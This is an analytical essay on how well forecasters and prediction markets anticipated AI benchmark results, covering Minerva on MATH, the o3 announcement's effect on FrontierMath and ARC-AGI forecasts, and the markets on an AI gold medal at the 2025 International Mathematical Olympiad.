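Google's model, Minerva, combined several changes, which Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, went through one at a time.

Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model, on technical papers and on web pages containing mathematics, including the formulas that earlier collections of web text had often filtered out. The prompts also led the model to write out its reasoning in steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. That technique had raised PaLM's score on an easier set of maths problems by about 40 points.

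Model size helped less than one might expect. The largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored only seven points higher than the 62-billion-parameter version. Clark's newsletter was therefore partly right about scaling, but other methods provided the gains that scaling did not.

The last ingredient was to generate many solutions to each problem and submit the most common answer. If a model is right only 35% of the time but spreads its errors over dozens of different wrong answers, the right answer will usually win the vote. Voting added almost 17 points to Minerva's score, an early example of gains from test-time compute, meaning the computation a model uses while answering. Without voting, Minerva would still have scored about 33%, well over twice the forecast.

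Contestants in August 2021 could hardly have extrapolated this from the published results, which came from older models that had not used step-by-step prompts or voting and showed barely any trend. But they could have looked at other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. Forecasters can't tell from precedents like this which new test will see a large jump or when, but they have good reason to give such a jump more probability.

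### How far the next forecasts moved

The contest cannot show how forecasts moved in the first hours after Minerva, because the question closed that day. But forecasters soon made new predictions for June 2023 on Hypermind and the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Steinhardt published his own. The table gives the median forecasts he recorded in July 2022, with the expected gain over the existing record in brackets.

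| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% (+13.8) | 72.5% (+5.0) |
| Metaculus | 74% (+23.7) | close to Steinhardt's |
| Steinhardt | 73% (+22.7) | 82% (+14.5) |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% (+19.3) | 86.4% (+18.9) |

A year earlier, Hypermind's MATH forecast for 2023 had been 21%, but anyone who had since read the news would have gone above 50%, because a record cannot fall. The contestants' apparent correction of nearly all of their error is therefore a weaker test than how much further progress they expected. Hypermind forecast 72% of the gain that followed on MATH and only 26% of the gain on MMLU, where the result again fell far outside its range. Metaculus overestimated the gain on MATH by about a quarter.

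Hypermind's MMLU forecast was low even given what was already public. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, held the record, but Minerva was much better on the scientific and mathematical third of the exams. Steinhardt calculated that combining the two models' strengths would have given 74.2%, more than Hypermind expected after another year of research. Someone would still have had to build such a model, and he put the chance of that at about 65%. Even so, Hypermind's median allowed for very little other improvement. Some of the entries may have been old forecasts that nobody had revised.

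Steinhardt combined several rough estimates. Extending the past rate of progress on MATH gave 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after large early gains, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. An estimate based on likely technical improvements also had a median of 71%. He then raised his forecast to 73%, partly because Metaculus was at 74%, so the two forecasts are not independent successes. Two outcomes are also far too few to establish calibration, although Sarma and colleagues describe these forecasts as the best calibrated in the experiment.

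Whether the Metaculus forecast for MATH was too high depends on which results the question counted. The 69.6% result came from an OpenAI paper that also described a better way of choosing among sampled answers. That method scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because its training used data that the question excluded. If it had counted, the 74% forecast would have been too low. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, and people disagreed about whether a model with a calculator should qualify.

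An exchange might also have attracted trades based on inside information that the contest missed. One Hypermind entrant had known GPT-4's MMLU score for many months before OpenAI published it, and so stayed out of that question. On an anonymous exchange, someone in the same position could have traded on the score, betraying the confidence of whoever had shared it.

The longer forecasts were still too low. In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecasts for MATH accuracy were 83% for mid-2024 and 88% for mid-2025. A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), settled at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The rules of the two questions may have differed, for example on calculator use, but the comparison suggests that forecasters who predicted the next year well still overestimated how much progress would slow after that. The final crowd median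 on Barnett's question was 95%, but this is less impressive because almost all of the relevant results were already public.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a larger group, the 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They were either superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, or experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other subjects. The tournament offered incentives but was not a market, so it produced no prices.

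Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers next merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts and asked for new forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Hadshar and the institute add that participants had incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. After four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views on existential threats, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

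News changed the MATH forecasts more than debate did. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached around when they submitted their forecasts. Some may have missed the announcement or run out of time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The AI experts ended with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Everyone stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

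By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
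| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four questions depend on how fast language models improve, so someone who misjudged that in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all of them. The evidence therefore favors the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give if the questions were independent. The expert figures may also rest on very few people. Hadshar counts only five domain experts on one of the tournament's questions about advanced AI and nine on another.

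The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters' low AI forecasts therefore weren't part of a general scepticism about technology.

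Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend algorithm. As the Forecasting Research Institute explains, many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Such conditions favour simple extrapolation and are the opposite of a regime change. In August 2021 the no-change algorithm would have predicted 6.9% for MATH, even further from the result than the contestants' forecasts.

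Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. An analysis of 64 AI questions in July 2021, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. In a separate prize tournament on AI progress, Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, although most of those questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In a later survey about 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median benchmark forecasts were close to the results, though one was about 20 points too low. Adding a fixed amount to every AI forecast would have helped with MATH in 2022 but worsened the forecast for altered images.

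## OpenAI's o3 announcement in December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. Weeks earlier, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, had tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2%. The announcement came partway through a survey that asked people to forecast AI scores for the end of 2025. People on Manifold and Metaculus were also forecasting results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that language models had done very badly on. Unlike with Minerva, the questions were still open, so forecasters could respond, and many raised their forecasts too far.

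### Scores that depend on spending

Developers can increase a model's test-time compute by letting it reason longer before it answers, or by taking a vote among many attempts at the same question, as Google did with Minerva. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to use long reasoning well, and it took that training further with o3.

ARC-AGI shows most clearly how much o3's score depended on computation. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT models took four years to climb from 0% to 5%. When ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested o3, the model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The second test used 172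 times as much computation, nearly all of it for the extra attempts. If scores rise with the logarithm of computation, that is about five percentage points for every tenfold increase.

Voting is more reliable with more attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a puzzle on 20% of attempts and its most common wrong answer on 15%. The right answer gets more votes than that wrong one only 44% of the time with six attempts, but more than 99% of the time with 1,024.

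People who extrapolated from earlier records assumed, usually without saying so, that developers would keep spending about the same amount per question. After o3, a single model could have several "best scores", depending on spending per question. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Nathan Lambert called the model a step change as influential as the release of GPT-4.

Some commenters in *o3*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, were less impressed. One thought the approach would work only for well-posed problems with easily checked answers. Another rejected the idea of a new scaling law, because a developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute on every question. That objection is serious for AI's economic value but matters less for a benchmark contract, because a benchmark has only a few hundred questions and a laboratory can afford to spend heavily on answering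 them once.

### A survey interrupted by the news

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024, when many people were asking whether AI progress had stalled, to 20 January 2025. After filtering, it had 421 respondents, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress.

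The organisers asked what the best score would be at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. They also asked about OpenAI's risk categories and company revenues. The benchmarks were FrontierMath, RE-Bench (seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution), SWE-bench Verified (500 real programming problems), Cybench (40 tasks from professional hacking competitions) and OSWorld (369 everyday tasks on a computer).

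Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast before the o3 announcement was around 30% below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. If these are percentage points, the medians were roughly 11% and 51%. Binksmith and colleagues point out that o3 had already passed the earlier median, so the typical forecast for December 2025 had proved too low before the end of 2024.

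People who had seen o3 started from a higher score and also expected roughly three times as much progress in the following year, which was too much. The early group started from a record of 2% and expected about nine more points. The later group started from 24%, the organisers' estimate of how much of o3's score should count, and expected about 27 more. The actual gain from there was 17 points.

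Part of the excess came from a change in who measured the scores. OpenAI had measured o3's score itself, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose scores are often somewhat lower. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%. From there, the remaining gain was 22 points, much closer to what the later group expected.

Respondents who answered after the announcement also generally gave higher forecasts for RE-Bench. But the two groups were different people, so the difference does not show that anyone revised a forecast, and news about o3 may have attracted respondents who were already optimistic. The organisers also updated the reference scores on the survey form several weeks after it opened. The later group therefore had access to both the news and a higher reference score, and comparing the medians cannot separate the two effects.

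Forecasters who answered after the o3 announcement did better overall than those who answered before it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists 413 ranked forecasters, of whom 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after. It ranks one staff member 41st overall and 8th among the early forecasters, so only eight of the top 41 had answered before the announcement. About 6% of the early forecasters therefore finished in the top 41, compared with about 12% of the later ones.

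### The results

Metaculus hosted the same questions, so its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gives a second set of forecasts, from February 2025. Only 8 to 15 people had answered each benchmark question there.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Survey median | Metaculus, February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
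| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |

The survey's almost perfect FrontierMath median combines forecasts that were far too low from one group with forecasts that were too high from another. If a third of respondents answered before o3, and nearly all of them gave forecasts below 40%, then 40% was only about the 25th percentile of the later forecasts. With a different mix of early and late respondents, the combined median could easily have missed by ten points or more.

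On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents based their forecasts on o3's score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because it was the best of five attempts. The highest score they counted in December 2024 was 62%. Someone who started from 72% and expected a 16-point gain would have forecast 88%, the survey's median. The same gain from 62% would have given 78%, which is closer to the result. Starting from o3's score can't fully explain the overestimate, because other respondents started from the old record of 55%.

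Two of the results are also less precise than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have beaten it. The OSWorld score is hard to compare with earlier ones because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

The one clear error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The organisers had told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% if added to 45%, so the outdated figure may account for about half of the error.

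Epoch AI looked for the rest of the explanation in the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some said the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Others expected labs to avoid publishing high scores because a model that excels at hacking competitions invites scrutiny. That argument conflates how capable models will be with how much companies will disclose, and the question depended on both.

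OpenAI's new o3 results covered FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and people who had seen the news tended to forecast scores that were too high on both. OpenAI announced no o3 score for Cybench or OSWorld, and the survey medians for those were 20 and 13 points too low, respectively. RE-Bench is an exception, because it had no o3 score either but its median was nearly right. Still, the errors suggest that people reacted strongly to the published scores and gave too little thought to how the same method would perform on other benchmarks.

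Respondents could also give a range they considered 80% likely to contain the result, and fewer than half did. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench.

### Prices on FrontierMath

The longest series of prices around the announcement comes from Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* The price was 31% on 30 November 2024 and 29% on 16 December, four days before o3 was announced. By April 2025 it had doubled to 60%, according to a list of related questions in Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*. It was back at 33% in September 2025 and at 35% in April 2026.

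The reversal suggests an overreaction but doesn't prove one. A contract with a deadline should lose value whenever time passes without much progress. The question also covers results up to 1 January 2027, and if a model passes 85% by then, the 60% price will have been a better forecast than the prices before and after it. The drift test from the first section is also inconclusive. The squared changes between these five prices add up to 0.17, compared with an expected 0.21 over the contract's whole life. By April 2026 the outcome was as uncertain as it was at the start, so the total will probably end up well above 0.21, but that can easily happen with a single contract in an efficient market.

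The prices for 2025 are a better test because the outcome is known. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* divided the possible scores into ranges, from 2–5% up to a top range of everything above 30%. By 18 January 2025, four weeks after the announcement, traders gave the top range 89%, and it proved correct. The market therefore took at most four weeks to adjust. Much of the adjustment may have happened within hours, but these prices are too far apart in time to show that.

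Manifold then opened a replacement market with higher ranges, and its prices were much less accurate. The first column shows prices from a small version with cash prizes that closed on 12 February 2025, and the second shows prices from the play-money version on Manifold in October.

| Score at the end of 2025 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
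| 40–45% (the result) | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

In February traders gave a 59% chance to scores above 50%. By October they thought a score under 35% was more likely than not. With each range treated as a separate contract, the average Brier score was 0.17 in February and 0.20 in October, both worse than the 0.14 that equal probabilities for all six ranges would have scored. This is only one outcome, and the cash version had just 14 traders, but the prices were least accurate when less than three months remained.

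Metaculus forecasters also guessed too high in early 2025 and later corrected. On *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which had 22 forecasters, their estimate fell from 65.7% in February to 42.4% in the last figure shown. Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold and the survey's later respondents were all reacting to the same announcement, so their high forecasts are not independent errors. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey admits making the same mistake. In May 2025 the analyst expected the record to clearly exceed 50% by December and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

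Traders also used prices on one exchange as evidence on another. In Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, people placed large orders at 35% to 40% in early 2025. One buyer said a Polymarket contract had made him more confident. Another trader replied that the Polymarket contract apparently required 90% and looked like free money for those betting against it. The Manifold contract settled No. Its price had been high compared with the cash market, where traders at the time gave only 38% to all scores from 65% upward. When people copy a price from another exchange, agreement between the two adds little evidence.

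### One ARC-AGI score, several decisions

Metaculus' ARC-AGI question, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), resolved on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. The median forecast had been July 2026, about a year and a half too late, though it came from only four forecasters.

The same result did not count in Manifold's market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*. Its creator had said he would limit running costs to roughly $10,000, in line with ARC Prize's public leaderboard. o3 scored 83% on the public puzzles within that limit and passed 85% only by spending far more, so the contract for 1 January 2025 settled No.

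One trader there admitted to losing play money by "trading too fast before reading the fine print". The trader was right that o3 was a breakthrough, but bought a contract whose conditions the breakthrough didn't meet. A sharp price rise in the first minutes after such news can therefore be a mistake even when everyone is right about the model.

o3's score could not count towards Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, because the competition barred closed models and used a private set of puzzles. The market's price was 49% on 16 December 2024 and had fallen to 12% by October 2025. ARC Prize confirmed in January 2025 that the $600,000 prize was still unclaimed. Anyone who read the 49% as the chance that some AI system would reach 85% was misled, since o3 did so on 20 December.

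The Metaculus question *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* still had a median forecast of July 2025 on 3 January 2025, two weeks after another question on the site had resolved. The first question may have had stricter rules, or its 11 forecasters may not have updated their answers.

### Cost limits and single attempts

o3's score on FrontierMath also depended on the rules. OpenAI showed a chart with two bars, one at 7% or 8% and one at 25%, and didn't explain the difference. Commenters on LessWrong thought the lower bar showed the score from a single attempt and the higher one the score from a vote among many attempts.

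The survey and the Manifold markets with score ranges used the same rules. A model's computing could not cost more than hiring a person to reach the same score. Voting was allowed, but a developer could not submit several answers and keep whichever one the grader marked correct. Eric Neyman, a trader, asked how o3 would count and guessed 5–10%. The organisers replied with two successive estimates, both comparing the cost per problem for o3 and for a person.

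| Estimate | o3, for 8% | o3, for 25% | Person, for 8% | Person, for 25% | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 | $10,000 | $200 | $1,000 | 16% |
| Revised | $7 | $1,200 | $200 | $1,000 | 24% |

In the first estimate, o3 costs a tenth as much as a person at a score of 8% and ten times as much at 25%. If both costs rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, they are equal about halfway between, at roughly 16%. In the revised estimate, o3 is only slightly more expensive than a person at 25%, so almost the whole score counts. The organisers revised the estimate mainly because they reread a social-media post by an Epoch AI employee and decided that it gave the total cost, not the cost per problem. Under either estimate, o3 had already beaten the survey's early median of about 11%, but it would not have done so under Neyman's.

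Other question writers had to make similar decisions quickly. On 21 December, the day after the announcement, the creator of Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* clarified that models could use any amount of compute. Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* also allowed unlimited spending, but only one submitted answer per problem. Prices on these questions are not comparable with those on the survey's version, even for the same score and date.

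A market question's rule on attempts can matter as much as its rule on cost. When the best single run on FrontierMath stood at 29%, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. A question that accepted a correct answer from any attempt by any model would have had a record almost twice as high.

The survey's organisers treated repeated attempts differently across benchmarks. They rejected o3's best-of-five score on SWE-bench Verified because a working programmer cannot see the hidden tests used to pick the best attempt. On RE-Bench, they accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score from 128 attempts because the whole run cost less than hiring a person. Both decisions are defensible, but few forecasters would have guessed them from the questions' titles.

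A market could resolve months earlier if it accepted a developer's own benchmark score instead of waiting for an independent one. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes on 31 January 2025 because OpenAI reported 32% for its smaller model o3-mini. One trader in the replacement market called that figure meaningless because it was more than double Epoch AI's own measurement. Another was 95% sure it was genuine and attributed the gap to extra test-time compute. The best score in Epoch AI's tests also passed 30% before 2026, so the dispute affected only the resolution date.

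The announced scores didn't necessarily apply to the model that OpenAI later released. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the released o3 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested. Manifold's market *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* was supposed to settle on OpenAI's figure for the released model, but OpenAI didn't publish one. Epoch AI had measured about 10%, and after waiting two weeks the market's creator settled it at "less than 30%".

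Another Manifold user wrote a question that limited how many tokens (pieces of text) a model could generate, and took the limit from o3's reported usage on ARC-AGI. The user later realised that the reported number covered all 1,024 attempts rather than one, so the limit was far looser than intended. The user considered cancelling the market but settled it as Yes, because a model had met the conditions as written.

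## The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the minimum for a gold medal. Traders on Manifold had put the chance of an AI gold above 80% in January, but at around 40% in the two weeks before the exam. The forecast became less accurate as the exam approached, even though AI models were getting better at mathematics.

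The IMO is a contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems worth seven points each, and they must write full proofs. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of contestants win gold. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and contestants needed five in the other seven.

### Two forecasters and a market in 2022

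The best-known forecasts of an AI gold came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who had been arguing about how AI progress would unfold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%. They bet bits of credibility. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

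Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which usually meant problem 6. If problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, problem 3 would count instead. This clause mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, a very hard algebra problem, but failed on problem 3, which was combinatorics. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google solved problem 6.

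A former IMO silver medallist warned in the comments that winning gold might be much easier for an AI than solving the hardest problem. The commenter argued that in a year like 2015, a specialised system could score 35 points without being remotely able to solve the final combinatorics problem. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both won gold with 35 points and failed to solve the final combinatorics problem, though they used general language models.

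Manifold soon had a market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One early trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and thought the trade "a steal", but complained that the money would be tied up for years. Even 40% was a much better forecast than either researcher's or the 8.6% that experts gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later that year. It is hard to give the traders much credit for this, since the market was new and they could earn little by correcting a price so long before it resolved.

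Forecasters on Metaculus started out much more sceptical. The median date on what appears to be Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would move the date earlier one time in eight. The evidence for predictable drift is a little stronger than that, because a year without a gold should by itself move the date later.

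### The rise to 91% and the fall

Two Manifold markets had different resolution criteria. The market on the bet resolved Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A stricter market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, required a gold-level score on the 2025 problems, reported by reliable publications within about a month. The table gives prices recorded on scattered dates.

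| Date | Market on the bet | Stricter market |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 58%, then 40% | |
| July 2024, after AlphaProof's silver | 69% | |
| January 2025 | 81–85% | 77% |
| February 2025 | 91% | |
| Between January and May 2025 | | 69% |
| May 2025 | 82% | 51% |
| About 1 July 2025 | | 44% |
| About 9 July 2025 | | 38% |
| About 12 July 2025 | 45% | |
| After OpenAI's announcement on 19 July | 93% | |

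The largest recorded rises came in July 2024. Manifold links a 20-point rise to a retracted article saying that DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level, and a 30-point rise to DeepMind's own announcement. If the two rises don't overlap, the price was around 20% just before them.

AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems, but some took up to three days, far beyond the time limit in the bet.

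The price rose above 80% after OpenAI announced o3, which puzzled some traders because o3 was poor at writing rigorous proofs. One pointed out that AlphaProof, the reason for the earlier jump, had "made no noise since July". Another replied that a new version would most likely appear around July 2025. The market was fairly liquid by Manifold's standards, and a purchase of 5,000 mana, the site's currency, moved the price only from 81% to 82%.

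In late March, researchers reported that leading language models scored under 5% on the USAMO, the US contest that helps select the national IMO team. Developers had trained these models mostly on problems with short, checkable answers, but the USAMO requires proofs. Manifold traders noted that Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% shortly afterwards, but one suspected that the model had already seen the problems. In May, Google announced that an unreleased version of Gemini 2.5, called Deep Think, had solved one of the harder USAMO problems. The stricter market was at 51% by 24 May but fell to 38% by 9 July.

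Some of the selling was based on weak evidence. One trader bought No after hearing the mathematician Terence Tao on a podcast. The trader inferred from Tao's remarks that AI could not solve the problems in time, and suspected that Tao had inside information.

### The gap between the two markets

In May the market on the bet was at 82%, while the stricter market was between 51% and 69%. Different rules can explain the gap. Yudkowsky had written about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might include a model finished months after the contest, while Christiano had written about an AI built before the IMO. Since either man could settle the market, a trader could expect a Yes even without a gold in July. Manifold traders worried that by December a company would claim a gold for a model that had already seen the solutions.

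The resolution-risk formula gives a rough size for this possibility. If a July gold was certain to count, and the stricter price was the chance of one, then the market on the bet should have cost

p + (1 − p) × b

where p is the stricter price and b is the chance of a Yes without a July gold. With p between 51% and 69%, a price of 82% implies that b was between 42% and 63%. By the second week of July the two prices were 45% and 38%, which implies a b of only 11%.

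A good part of the fall from 82% to 45% was probably due to the rules. Christiano had said in the winter that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. By July he had published much more detailed terms, but he still accepted that Yudkowsky might reasonably claim victory for a later attempt. The stricter market is a better guide to what traders thought about AI, and its price also halved, from 77% to 38%.

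### What silence was worth

By early July no laboratory had said it was preparing for the contest, and no public model was close to gold. Traders did allow for unreleased systems. In another Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, the price was 12%, 26 points below the stricter market. The difference was roughly the price of gold from an unpublished model, though only nine people had traded at 12%.

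The odds of a gold are 3.3 to 1 at 77% and 0.6 to 1 at 38%. By Bayes' rule, for silence alone to justify that drop, it would have to be about 5.5 times as likely if no gold was coming as if one was. Labs with nothing to announce are always silent, so a lab on course for gold would have had to reveal it beforehand about 82% of the time.

That is far too high, because a laboratory cannot take the July exam in May and has little reason to promise a gold it may not get. OpenAI could hardly have given much warning, since its techniques were new and, according to its researcher Noam Brown, the result surprised many people inside the company. If there was a 20% chance that news of a coming gold would get out, the absence of news justified lowering the probability of a gold from 77% to about 73%.

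Silence about past contests is better evidence. Before the IMO, Epoch AI asked why Google had not shown off AlphaProof on the USAMO or on the Putnam, the leading US contest for undergraduates. Google might have stopped investing in it, or found further progress too expensive. A lab might also try the IMO, do badly and say nothing, or keep a gold-level system secret. All of these possibilities would make a Yes resolution less likely. Some traders also put a lot of weight on the chance that nobody would bother to enter.

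An Epoch AI analyst gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released the results. A trader who accepted that figure and ignored every other system would price the market at 45% if the chance of a release was 64%, and at 38% if it was 54%. By this reasoning, the July prices were low but defensible.

The last part of the fall is harder to justify, because three days without news after the exam should have moved the price very little. Commenters later remembered prices of about 40% and about 26% just before the announcement, perhaps from different markets. One of them said the price had been 50% a week earlier and had dropped because nobody reported an attempt. But students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July, and the organisers had asked AI companies to hold back their results. In 2024, Google DeepMind had not announced its silver until 25 July.

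Poor results from public models may have contributed. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, found that the best public model scored about 31%, well short of a medal. This was good evidence about public models but much weaker evidence about unreleased systems.

### An unusually suitable exam

The traders may also have been unlucky. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. His ratings for the 2025 problems range from 5 for the easiest to 50 for the hardest.

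| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. Only one of the 25 exams from 2000 to 2024 had at least five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, so a trader going by that record would have given the 2025 exam about a 4% chance of having that many. The USAMO problem that Deep Think had solved by May was rated 30, harder than any of the five that OpenAI and Google solved in July. The problem they didn't solve was far harder than any an AI had solved before.

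The golds are therefore weaker evidence of a jump in ability than they appeared from the headlines, and the 40% a trader paid in June may have been reasonable for a normal exam. Epoch AI's analyst had given a language model only a 5% chance of solving problem 3 or 6, or showing real creativity. Two models solved problem 3, but it was one of the easiest problems to appear in that position.

Human contestants also did well on the five easy problems, so the gold medal threshold was 35 points, and a system needed perfect marks on all five to reach it. A model that solves each problem 85% of the time, independently, would solve all five only 44% of the time. At 95% per problem, it would solve all five 77% of the time. Epoch AI was most impressed by the systems' reliability, because each could submit only one answer per problem.

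However, the start-up Harmonic solved the same five problems, using formal proofs, so a lucky run by a single laboratory is not a good explanation. The problems were public by 17 and 18 July, and anyone who knew the contest could see that five of them were tractable. The price should therefore have been rising on those days, even if the choice of problems was lucky.

### The drift test

The drift test adds up the squared changes in a price and compares the total with p(1 − p), where p is the starting price. For the market on the bet, the recorded prices from 58% in 2022 to the final payout give a total of 0.53, compared with an expected 0.24. If the price did touch 26% just before the announcement, the total is 0.78.

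Both totals suggest too much movement, but neither is remarkable for a single contract. Even in an efficient market, there can be up to a 46% chance of movement of at least 0.53 and up to a 31% chance of at least 0.78. The real total must have been higher, because scattered prices miss the daily ups and downs, some of which would be noise.

A more telling calculation uses the round trip from 91% to 45% and back. Let r be the chance that a contract at 91% later falls to 45%. If it falls that far, it is worth 45 cents at that moment. If it never does, it can be worth at most $1. So in an efficient market

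0.91 ≤ 0.45r + (1 − r)

and r is at most 16%. The contract must then pay Yes, which happens 45% of the time from there. The whole round trip therefore has a probability of at most 7%, or 3% if the low point was 26%.

These figures make the price path look worse than it was, because they start from a peak chosen in hindsight. The orders at 91% were also for only 50 or 100 mana. Starting from 85%, the chance of the price falling to 45% and the market still resolving YES is up to 12%. The price path gives some support to a reader who already suspected that traders overreact, but it can't establish on its own that they do.

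The case against the traders depends more on the reasons they gave than on how the price moved. A price should fall steadily through weeks without news only if good news could have arrived in those weeks, and most of the news about this contest could come only after 16 July.

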